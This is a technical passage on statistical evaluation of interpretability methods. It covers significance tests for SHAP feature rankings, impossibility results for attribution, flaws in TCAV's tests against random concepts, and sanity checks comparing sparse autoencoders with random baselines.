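Many attribution methods use random sampling, so a second run on the same input can produce a different ranking. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) tests whether the top ranks would stay the same with unlimited sampling. For the top-ranked feature, the null hypothesis is that its score under unlimited sampling would not be the highest.

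The test needs each feature's estimated score and the standard error of that estimate. Suppose SHAP gives late payments 0.30, debt 0.24 and salary 0.22, all with standard errors of 0.02, and the other columns score much lower:

1. Compare late payments with every column below it and keep the largest p-value. Here it comes from debt. The gap of 0.06 is 2.1 times its standard error of 0.028, which gives a p-value of 0.03.
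2. If that p-value is below the chosen level, say 0.05, compare the second-ranked column with every column below it. Debt leads salary by only 0.02, which gives a p-value of 0.48.
3. Stop at the first failure. Only the first rank is verified.

Late payments were chosen for testing because they scored highest, which makes their lead look larger than it is. The test corrects for this by computing the p-value from only the part of the normal distribution consistent with late payments scoring highest. In this example, that doubles the ordinary one-sided p-value. Because the procedure stops at the first failed test, it needs no further correction for multiple comparisons. A second version tests whether the top K features are the right set, regardless of their order.

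Both versions assume that the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known variances. The common KernelSHAP algorithm uses the same samples for every feature, so its estimates are not fully independent. To check how much this matters, Goldwasser and Hooker ran KernelSHAP and another SHAP algorithm 50 times on each of 30 inputs from each of five tabular datasets, and treated the most common ranking as the true one. The error rate did not exceed the chosen level for any input.

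The test often confirmed few of the feature ranks. On a dataset of German credit applicants, it could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at the 5 per cent level. At the more lenient 20 per cent level, it typically confirmed two ranks and never more than six.

More sampling can settle a close ranking. In the loan example, separating debt from salary would take about eight times as many samples if the gap stayed the same. But a tester who keeps sampling until the result is significant will get too many false positives. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two methods to avoid this. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that stays valid however often the tester checks the result. StableSHAP uses the size of the gap to estimate how many samples it needs, then discards the old samples for the two features it could not separate and draws new ones. StableSHAP was generally faster,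 while SPRT-SHAP usually failed to confirm the order of the top five features within its sampling limit.

A verified ranking may still be unfaithful, because the test compares SHAP's estimates with SHAP's own exact scores and does not check whether those scores reflect what the model computes. A method that ranked columns alphabetically would give the same ranking every time, whatever the model computed. Raskutti and colleagues likewise warn that a stable conclusion can be about the wrong kind of importance.

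Differences between runs can also have causes other than sampling noise. Giesecke and colleagues trained a new network on new data in each of their ten simulated experiments. They found SHAP's rankings highly unstable across the experiments and questioned its usefulness for that reason, but some of the instability may reflect real differences between the networks.

### When the scores cannot answer the question

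Even exact scores may not answer a user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a set of reference inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score is the same as if its function were the whole model.

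SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone conducting a hypothesis test with only the scores as data. The null hypothesis might be that small changes in an applicant's income would not affect the model's output, and the alternative that they would affect it by at least some stated amount. Specificity is the probability that the user accepts the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that the user considers possible. The theorem is that, for any rule the user might apply to the scores:

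specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so it reaches this limit. The same is true when deciding whether the output would rise or fall with income, or when choosing between any other two patterns of behaviour near the input.

To see why, suppose a model's only feature is income, and its output is 0.6 for an applicant and 0.4 on average for the reference applicants. By completeness, income must get a score of 0.2, the difference between the two. The score is the same whether the output is rising, falling or flat around this applicant's income, as long as the outputs at other incomes keep the average at 0.4. Linearity extends the argument to more features, because income gets the same score if the model has other features but doesn't use them.

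The theorem therefore requires a model class flexible enough to bend in this way, such as reasonably large neural networks. It also requires some reference inputs to lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about.

A worst case over all possible models might not represent the models that people train. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, and recorded whether the output was sensitive to that feature and in which direction the output moved. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results little better than chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients, LIME and smoothed gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

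Bilodeau and colleagues' results are compatible with Kechyn's finding that SHAP beat random order on sales forecasts. Kechyn's deletion test replaced inputs with neutral values, which can be a large change, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues studied small changes around the real value. More sampling would not help with small changes, because their theorem applies to exact SHAP scores. A SHAP ranking can therefore pass Goldwasser and Hooker's test and still be uninformative about small changes.

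The theorem does not cover linear models, because their scores do reveal how the output responds to each feature. It also does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. For a small enough change, gradients correctly show whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even then.

The theorem also applies only to users who rely on the scores alone. Anyone who can run the model can change the feature and observe the output, as AICO and SHAP-XRT do. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a watermark of ten pixels, assuming a limit on how sharply the model's output can change. If a 5 per cent change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1 per cent, a user with about 20,000 runs has a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting it, with no risk of a false alarm.

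## Does a human-defined concept matter more than a random one?

A network that classifies photographs has no input called "striped" that a tester can change, so the tester must first find how the network represents stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced the standard method for this, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

### From pictures to a score

To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" label, the tester follows five steps:

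1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped fabrics, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. It finds a flat boundary between them. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the concept.
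4. For each photograph of a zebra, compute the directional derivative, which is how fast the network's zebra score rises as the activations move in the direction of the CAV.
5. Count the photographs with a positive derivative. Their share is the TCAV score.

Multiplying the gradient by the CAV entry by entry and adding the products gives the derivative in step 4. In a layer with only two activations, the CAV might be (0.6, 0.8). If the zebra score for one photograph rises by 2 per unit of the first activation and falls by 1 per unit of the second, the derivative is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. For another photograph, with a gradient of (1, −1), it is −0.2. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive derivative, the TCAV score is 0.8. A TCAV score near 1 means that moving the activations in the stripes direction raises the zebra score for almost every zebra photograph, a score near 0 means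 that it lowers the zebra score for almost every one, and 0.5 means no consistent effect. The TCAV score ignores the size of the derivatives, so a tiny positive one counts as much as a large positive one.

The tester defines a concept with pictures, so it doesn't have to be one of the labels the network learned. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered more to the label "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. A "female" concept also scored as highly relevant to the label "apron".

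*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* includes one experiment in which the right answer is approximately known. Four networks learned to classify zebras, cabs and cucumbers from pictures with a caption written in them, and the share of wrong captions differed between the networks. A network that relied on the captions should do badly on pictures without them, so accuracy on those pictures shows how much each network used the image itself. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores followed that accuracy closely. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps of two of these networks picked the more important concept 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

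### Any set of pictures gives a CAV

The five steps can also be completed when the "concept" is a set of unrelated photographs. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels has 100,352 activations. With so many dimensions and only 100 pictures, a flat boundary can almost always separate any 50 of them from the other 50. The classifier then produces a CAV, which is used to calculate a TCAV score.

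Testing the classifier on new pictures exposes this kind of CAV, because a classifier trained to separate two random sets should be right only about half the time. But high accuracy shows only that the layer encodes the concept. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a network encodes a concept, which the classifier's accuracy measures, from whether the network uses it for a prediction, which the derivatives are meant to measure. In the original experiments, classifiers recognised colours accurately at every layer, and colour surely doesn't matter to every label. A tester therefore needs to know what TCAV score an irrelevant direction would get.

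### Two versions of the t-test

The original t-test checks whether the average TCAV score, typically over 500 training runs, differs from 0.5 in either direction. Each run uses the same concept pictures and a new batch of random ones, because a meaningful concept should behave consistently across runs. A Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. At one layer, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

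A later version replaces the fixed value of 0.5 with measured scores. As *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes it, the tester also trains CAVs to separate random pictures from other random pictures, then uses a t-test to compare the average score of these random CAVs with that of the concept CAVs. This is safer than assuming a random average of 0.5, because the actual average is often close to 0.5 but need not equal it. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) normally train 30 CAVs per concept and require a p-value below 0.01, using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads.

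Dembinsky and colleagues describe both concept studies in their list as comparisons of real and random concepts. That fits TCAV, at least in its later version, but the other study, *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models* (Adel, Ghahramani and Weller, 2018), never compares a real concept with a random one. Its methods transform a model's internal representation so that single dimensions follow attributes people understand, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit. The score measures how well a linear rule predicts each attribute from the dimension most informative about it. On handwritten digits, the paper's better method scored 95.2 per cent and an existing method, InfoGAN, scored 83.3. The paper used a paired t-test to assess significance. It used random choice only in a separate experiment, as a baseline for deciding which images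 a person should label next.

Those scores show that one method beats another, but not how far either beats chance. Adel and colleagues could have measured this by shuffling the attribute labels among the images and repeating both steps. The shuffled score would probably be somewhat better than guessing, since the best of many dimensions can match even shuffled labels by chance.

### A score of 0.51

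Given enough runs, both versions of the t-test can pass a concept that has almost no effect. Suppose 500 runs give a mean TCAV score of 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10 / √500, or 0.0045, so t = 0.01 / 0.0045 = 2.2 and the p-value is about 0.026. That is significant at the 0.05 level but just misses the corrected threshold of 0.025. Another 50 runs with the same average would bring the p-value below that threshold too.

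But in an average run, the concept pushes 51 of 100 zebras towards the label and 49 away from it. If the scores are normally distributed, the concept pushes most zebras away from the label in about 46 per cent of runs. With 30 runs instead of 500, t would be 0.55, which is not statistically significant.

Even when the concept CAVs are compared with random ones, the same difference becomes statistically significant with enough runs. If 500 random CAVs average 0.50 with the same spread, t falls to 1.6, but with 1,000 runs on each side it is back to 2.2.

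### Why a random direction can score far from 0.5

Reporting the average score next to the p-value would let readers notice when a statistically significant score is only 0.51. But irrelevant directions often have scores far from 0.5, and reporting the average would not reveal this more serious flaw.

The tester uses one CAV for all the zebra photographs, and the gradients for those photographs tend to be similar, so a random direction that raises the zebra score for one photograph will probably raise it for most of the others. In the extreme case, where the network is purely linear after the tested layer, the gradient is the same for every input. Nicolson and colleagues point out that each CAV then scores exactly 0 or 1, and they leave such layers out of their tests. Pfau and colleagues found that scores moved steadily towards these extremes in layers closer to the output. Random CAVs can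 therefore average 0.5 even if none of them scores close to 0.5.

Retraining doesn't correct for this, because the concept pictures stay the same. The effect is easiest to calculate for a simple kind of CAV, the average activation of the concept pictures minus the average activation of the random ones. Suppose the "concept" is 50 holiday photographs, each run uses 50 new random pictures, and the layer has the same gradient for every zebra. A run scores 1 if the concept average lies further along the gradient than the random average, and 0 otherwise. The concept average is also a random draw, but the tester makes it only once. If it lies one standard deviation above the middle of the random averages, it will exceed 84 per cent of them. The 500 runs then have a mean score of about 0.84, and the t-test overwhelmingly rejects a mean of 0.5.

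The holiday photographs would fail the test only if they lay within about 0.11 standard deviations of the middle, which happens roughly 9 per cent of the time. So about nine in ten meaningless concepts of this kind would pass. The later version of the test has the same flaw. With 30 CAVs on each side, comparing means of 0.84 and 0.50 gives t = 3.0 and a p-value of 0.004.

Using more random pictures per run makes the problem worse. With 1,000 instead of 50, the random averages hardly vary, so the same holiday photographs score 1 in almost every run and would look to the tester like a perfectly consistent concept.

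The 500 runs are repeated measurements of a single set of concept pictures. A fairer comparison would use many sets of holiday photographs and count how many have an average score at least as extreme as 0.84. In this example about 32 per cent would, so the result is far from statistically significant.

### Shuffled labels

Pfau and colleagues built a test on this principle for their variant of TCAV, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV). RCAV moves the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and records the change in the label's probability, whereas TCAV uses a derivative. The score for a class is the share of images whose probability does not fall, minus 0.5, so an irrelevant concept should score around 0. RCAV also trains each CAV against other concepts, such as stripes against dots and zigzags, with 100 to 300 pictures of each.

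To build the null distribution, the tester shuffles the labels, so that each picture is called striped, dotted or zigzagged at random, then trains a CAV on the shuffled labels and scores it. After 500 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from 0 as the real CAV's score. This formula omits Phipson and Smyth's recommended step of adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator. The tester then applies a Bonferroni correction.

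Pfau and colleagues counted false positives by testing concepts that looked unrelated to the class, colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark", at five layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. TCAV's t-test gave a false positive every time, with or without correction. RCAV's false positive rate was 5 per cent for colours and 13 per cent for textures before correction, and zero for both after it.

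They then combined each score with each test, to see which change had made the difference. These are the uncorrected false positive rates for textures and sharks:

| Test | RCAV score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 93% | 100% |
| Comparison with uniformly random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| Comparison with shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the test, since using shuffled labels with the same score cut the rate from 93 to 13 per cent. Random vectors are an easier baseline to beat than shuffled labels, probably because a vector generated without any pictures points in directions that real activations rarely take.

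The percentages are imprecise because they come from only 15 tests, covering three textures at five layers, so 13 per cent would be two tests and 60 per cent would be nine. Tests of the same texture at neighbouring layers are also hardly independent. These results may not be false positives, since Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for GoogLeNet's use of texture in sharks. They chose the pairs because a connection seemed unlikely.

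The 60 per cent rejection rate for TCAV with shuffled labels needs an explanation, because a permutation test should reject a true null hypothesis only 5 per cent of the time. GoogLeNet may respond to texture when it classifies sharks. But the test can also reject the null hypothesis when texture is irrelevant to sharks, because the null hypothesis is that striped and dotted pictures produce the same activations. These activations differ, so the null hypothesis is false whether or not the network uses texture to classify sharks. A real texture gives a different kind of direction from a shuffled one, and that direction may have a more extreme score even if the network doesn't use it. To test relevance more directly, the tester would need a null distribution made of real concepts unrelated to the class.

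In another experiment, Pfau and colleagues had a known right answer to check against. They trained a network on images of lymph-node tissue after raising the contrast of the cancerous ones, then measured how much its prediction for each test image moved when they changed the contrast by 3 per cent. Given pairs of images, RCAV correctly identified the one more sensitive to contrast 92 per cent of the time and TCAV 45 per cent, where guessing would give 50. They conclude that TCAV does no better than random for individual images, but that holds only for the layer in their main comparison. At three other layers, TCAV was right 68 to 70 per cent of the time and RCAV 83 to 91. TCAV was also designed to describe whole classes rather than individual images.

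### How many random pictures?

A significance test is of little use if the score changes from one run to the next. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* gives the example of a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, with the same network and concept. The paper proves that the variance of a CAV is inversely proportional to the number of random examples. Experiments with 10 to 300 random examples per CAV confirmed this for images, tables, text and models that combine images with text.

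In most of the experiments, though, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling at some point, or hardly fell at all, as more random examples went into each CAV. This is probably because the score depends only on the sign of each derivative. Suppose that of 100 zebra photographs, 60 have a clearly positive derivative, 20 have a clearly negative one, and 20 have a true derivative of zero. More random examples bring the estimates for those last 20 closer to zero, but each estimate is still either positive or negative. If all 20 change sign together, the score jumps between 0.60 and 0.80, however many random examples are used.

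No fixed number of random examples makes a TCAV score reliable. The paper recommends training a single CAV on as many random examples as is practical if the tester needs a stable direction, for example to steer a model's behaviour. If the tester needs a stable score instead, it is better to divide the same examples among many runs of modest size and average the results. The tester has to work out the exact number of examples and runs again for each network, layer and implementation.

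Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice to divide the examples among runs, because smaller runs give noisier CAVs, which pull the average score towards 0.5. If the derivative for a photograph is typically two standard errors above zero when all the examples go into one CAV, it will be positive 98 per cent of the time. Dividing the examples among 25 runs makes each run's standard error five times as large, so the derivative is positive only 66 per cent of the time, and the photograph's average contribution to the score falls from 0.98 to 0.66. Two studies that use different run sizes can therefore report different scores for the same network.

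Their alternative, α-TCAV, trains one CAV on all the examples and replaces the yes-or-no vote with a graded one. The tester divides each derivative by its standard error and uses the normal distribution to convert the result to a number between 0 and 1. A derivative of zero counts as 0.5, one standard error above zero as 0.84, and two as 0.98. If the estimates are normally distributed, each number is the probability that the concept's true influence on that photograph is positive, given no prior reason to expect either sign. A gentler conversion gives a score with the same average as the multi-run score and a variance that is never larger. For a neutral concept and a single photograph, the variance is about a third smaller.

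α-TCAV would also handle the holiday photographs better, because its standard error includes the uncertainty that comes from the choice of concept pictures. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* treats those pictures as fixed. For a truly neutral concept, the graded vote on a single photograph is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 0.95 only 5 per cent of the time. But a high vote still says nothing about the size of the influence. With enough pictures, a concept with a minute positive effect will score close to 1.

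### Layers that disagree

Nicolson and colleagues found that a concept's measured influence can also depend on the layer. They built Elements, an artificial dataset of pictures containing simple objects with known shapes, colours and textures. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although the classifiers recognised crosses with more than 93 per cent accuracy at both. In a network trained on ImageNet, results from a late layer suggested that stripes raised the score for "tiger" and "leopard", while those from earlier layers suggested no effect.

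To measure how common this is, they counted how many layers put a concept on the same side of the random average. For 14 per cent of the concept–class combinations they tried on ImageNet, and 23 per cent on Elements, at least a quarter of the layers put the concept on the opposite side from the rest. Testing a single layer can't reveal this, so they recommend training CAVs at several.

### A significant concept can stand for another one

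Stripes may score higher than random pictures because the network uses stripes, or because it uses something that tends to appear with them. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on two versions of the Elements dataset to illustrate this. In one version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores at several layers, as they should. In the other version, triangles could be any colour, but only triangles were red. "Red" then had a high score too, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" pointed in more similar directions.

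They conclude that the score for "red" is misleading. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so they think it probably didn't use colour. Perfect accuracy does rule out a network that requires triangles to be red, because such a network would miss the blue ones. But the network could still treat red as extra evidence for a triangle, since that evidence is never wrong in this dataset. Testing it on a picture of a red striped square would help show whether it does. The TCAV score can't show this because it is high either way, and a comparison with random CAVs can't because random pictures don't share the link between red and triangles.

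Changing the comparison pictures may help. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* proposes relative CAVs, which separate one concept from related concepts instead of from random pictures. A tester could train a CAV to separate red triangles from blue and green ones, so that shape no longer distinguishes the two sets. Nicolson and colleagues also suggest comparing the CAVs with each other. CAVs for opposite concepts should point in dissimilar directions, and an unexpected similarity is a sign that one CAV contains another concept.

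They tested their advice on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of skin. When the comparison pictures were random, the classifiers for medical concepts such as "irregular streaks" were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. Using pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to between 60 and 75 per cent. But it also made the CAV for regular blood vessels more similar to the one for irregular blood vessels than to any other, probably because both used the same comparison pictures.

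Concepts that should be irrelevant to the diagnosis were easier to recognise, with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy, but their scores were hard to interpret. A ruler in the photograph appeared to raise the melanoma score at one layer and lower it at another. The CAV for "dark borders" responded mainly to the top edge of the picture. Flipping the concept pictures at random made the classifier more accurate, but the CAV still responded unevenly across the picture.

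The medical concepts, by contrast, had scores that looked convincing. Many were consistent across layers, and irregular features pushed the network towards "malignant", as a dermatologist would expect. But Nicolson and colleagues decline to interpret these scores, because neither set of comparison pictures produced CAVs that reliably represented their named concepts.

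## Do automatically extracted concepts beat random directions?

TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of and collected pictures for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from a model's activations alone, and researchers then try to work out what each one represents.

The idea behind SAEs is superposition: a layer may represent many more concepts than it has activations, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. The activations for any one token would then be a sum of a few directions. An SAE tries to recover those directions in two steps, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write as:

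z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b_dec

The list x holds the layer's activations. The encoder (W_enc and b_enc) turns it into m strengths, one per direction, and the function f sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction d by its strength and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reconstruct x accurately while keeping few directions active. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, x has 2,304 numbers. Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs 73,728 directions, 32 times as many, with about 160 active on each token in the main comparisons.

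Nobody has a list of the right directions for a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues used four common ones:

- Reconstruction is usually reported as explained variance, which is 1 if x̂ always equals x and 0 if it is no better than always predicting the average.
- For automated interpretability, a language model reads the texts that activate a direction most strongly and describes what they have in common. Another model uses the description to guess which of 100 further texts activate the direction. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5.
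- Sparse probing looks for the direction that best separates texts with a known property, such as being in French, from other texts. A simple classifier then uses only that direction's strength, or the strengths of the best five. Guessing again scores 0.5.
- Causal editing replaces some of the strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Afterwards the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone.

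### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

To test whether accurate reconstruction means an SAE has found the right directions, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. The SAEs had the correct number of directions and the correct average number active per example.

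The measure of success was cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. When all the true directions were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of the three, BatchTopK, reached a similarity of 0.8 with only three of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of them. TopK keeps a fixed number of directions active for every example, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule allows fewer alternative solutions.

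In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true directions, while the others recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages count rare and common directions equally. If the recovered directions were exactly the most common ones, recovering 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions would cover 50 to 59 per cent of all occurrences in the data, and TopK's 43 per cent would cover nearly 99 per cent. A dictionary of 3,200 random directions would practically never come within 0.8 of any true one. So in this version the SAEs clearly beat random directions, although three of them missed most of the true directions. The version with equally common directions is stronger evidence that good reconstruction proves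 little.

The result may also depend on the data and training settings. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs of five designs on a different artificial dataset, with 16,384 true directions. Chanin then paired each SAE direction with a true one and found an average similarity between 0.56 and 0.79. This measure is more lenient because it covers only 4,096 true directions, the number each SAE had room for.

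### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with one part held at or near random values. If the usual scores depend on what that part learns, an ordinary SAE should do much better than these baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Its encoder still learns when to activate each one.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights that never change, so chance largely determines which texts activate each direction. The SAE still learns the directions themselves and the thresholds for activating them.
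- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions that can move during training, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The table gives average scores over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing scores are for a single direction.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
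| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, summarising the scores as 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the baselines' probing score comes from the frozen decoder and their editing score from the soft-frozen one. The frozen decoder did noticeably worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did noticeably worse on probing. Choosing the best baseline separately for each score makes random parts look more capable than any single baseline was.

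The frozen decoder is also a weak test of probing and interpretability, because neither score uses the decoder. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained SAE for the same layer, which paired each strength with the wrong direction. He also built an SAE with random encoder and decoder weights and set its threshold to match the trained SAE's number of active directions, about 125 per token.

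| SAE | Sparse probing (five directions) | Automated interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Trained, with decoder shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling ruined causal editing but left the probing and interpretability scores unchanged. An SAE with a frozen decoder can do well on those two scores because its encoder has learned normally, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for them. It scored 0.638 on probing, against 0.721 for the trained SAE. Only about 30 per cent of its directions scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

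The fully random SAE did clearly worse than the trained one on all three measures in the table. It also scored lower on two others, which Chanin advises against using because they fail other checks. He repeated each evaluation three times, and the scores in the table barely changed. But he tested only one trained SAE, so the repeats don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

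Even so, the random SAE's probing score of 0.744 is high, about two-thirds of the way from guessing to the trained SAE's score. Chanin warns that someone who saw only this score might mistake a random SAE for a weak but meaningful one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of directions will line up with any given property. Random combinations of informative activations are also still informative.

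### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder was the only baseline that equalled trained SAEs on causal editing, so the claim that random directions are good enough for editing depends on how random this decoder's directions are. A similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. The turned direction can be 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a learned direction at right angles to it, which gives it a similarity of 0.6 to the learned direction. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

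Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen direction can reach a given true direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match but not a similarity of 0.6, which may be enough to edit a fact.

Their measurements suggest that this freedom matters. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and then 0.681. It was 0.562 when the directions were drawn the same way but frozen completely. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the target fact and succeed completely on the others. Most of the soft-frozen decoder's editing ability therefore disappears when its directions cannot move. The limit hardly affected its probing score, however.

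Korznikov and colleagues chose 0.8 because SAEs seemed to learn most of what they needed for reconstruction before their directions had moved far. In one ordinary training run, explained variance reached 0.82 after a tenth of the training, compared with 0.86 at the end, and similarities with the starting directions were still around 0.8. They take this as a sign of "lazy training", in which small adjustments to random directions account for most of the reconstruction performance. The soft-frozen decoder therefore stops its directions roughly where an ordinary SAE's were after a tenth of its training, which makes it closer to a partly trained SAE than to a random one.

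### What three training runs can show

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with five versions of the baselines across two SAE designs and three layers, giving 30 comparisons per measure. They used one-sided Welch's t-tests with three training runs on each side. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing.

Trained SAEs were significantly better than baselines with a fully frozen encoder or decoder in 19 of 24 comparisons for probing and 20 of 24 for editing, but significantly better than the soft-frozen decoder in only two of six for probing and none of six for editing. One of the 24 fully frozen baselines failed to train and explained no variance. Korznikov and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests, but chance alone would produce only about three significant results in the 60 probing and editing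 comparisons.

A non-significant result with three runs is poor evidence that two SAEs are equally good. The trained SAE had a probing score of 0.72 (standard deviation 0.026), and the SAE with a frozen decoder had 0.69 (standard deviation 0.014). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.08. The trained SAE could therefore be slightly worse than the frozen-decoder SAE, or its advantage over guessing could be about 40 per cent larger.

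The interpretability scores come from a single run and 200 directions per SAE. When Chanin scored 200 randomly chosen directions from one trained SAE several times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.010. That much noise makes a gap of 0.03 between two single runs hard to interpret, even before allowing for differences between training runs.

Some of the significant differences are tiny. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on the editing test, and the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52. An edit with no effect would score 0.5, and all of these scores are close to that, so we can learn little about either kind of SAE from the editing test at those layers.

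### Random directions that are always active

Random directions can also score well because they are active too often. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) estimated how many of an SAE's directions changed a language model's output by more than a set amount. The estimate was 328 for the trained SAE and 225 with a random decoder. With a random encoder it was 3,040, about nine times the trained SAE's score. The random encoder activated nearly all of the SAE's 16,000 or so directions, and each one fed into a meaningful decoder direction.

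*SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predicting clinical trial results, found a similar problem with names for directions. It first tested whether each direction was active on passages written to fit its name, but this did not separate SAE directions from random directions or single neurons. It then tested each direction on passages written for a different direction's name. Random directions and neurons still scored between 36 and 66 per cent, while SAE directions scored 2 to 4 per cent. The mismatched names showed that the original test gave directions credit for being active on almost any text.

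Baselines with random parts may need more active directions even when everything else is trained. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), SAEs with random decoders had about 1,177 active directions per token at one layer of an image model, compared with 552 for trained SAEs. In every setting tested, the SAEs with random decoders reconstructed the activations less accurately than trained SAEs despite using more active directions.

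### SAEs trained on random models

An experimenter can also leave the SAE free to learn and randomize the language model instead. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the normal model and on three random versions:

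- one with every weight replaced by random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weights
- one that did the same but kept the embeddings, the learned vectors that represent each token as it enters the model
- the model's own starting weights, before any training

As a control, they fed the normal model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so the same word never had the same vector twice. The SAEs had 64 times as many directions as activations, kept 32 active, and trained on 100 million tokens. For 100 directions from each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote a description and then judged whether marked tokens in new texts fitted it.

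In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which these scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and in which SAEs found much more structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. These methods therefore often fail to distinguish trained models from random ones, but not always.

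A random model can produce interpretable directions because it still turns each token into a consistent vector, and an SAE can learn to detect that vector. One direction from a fully random model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its description, about people or entities with authority, was wrong. In the trained model, one direction was active on "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

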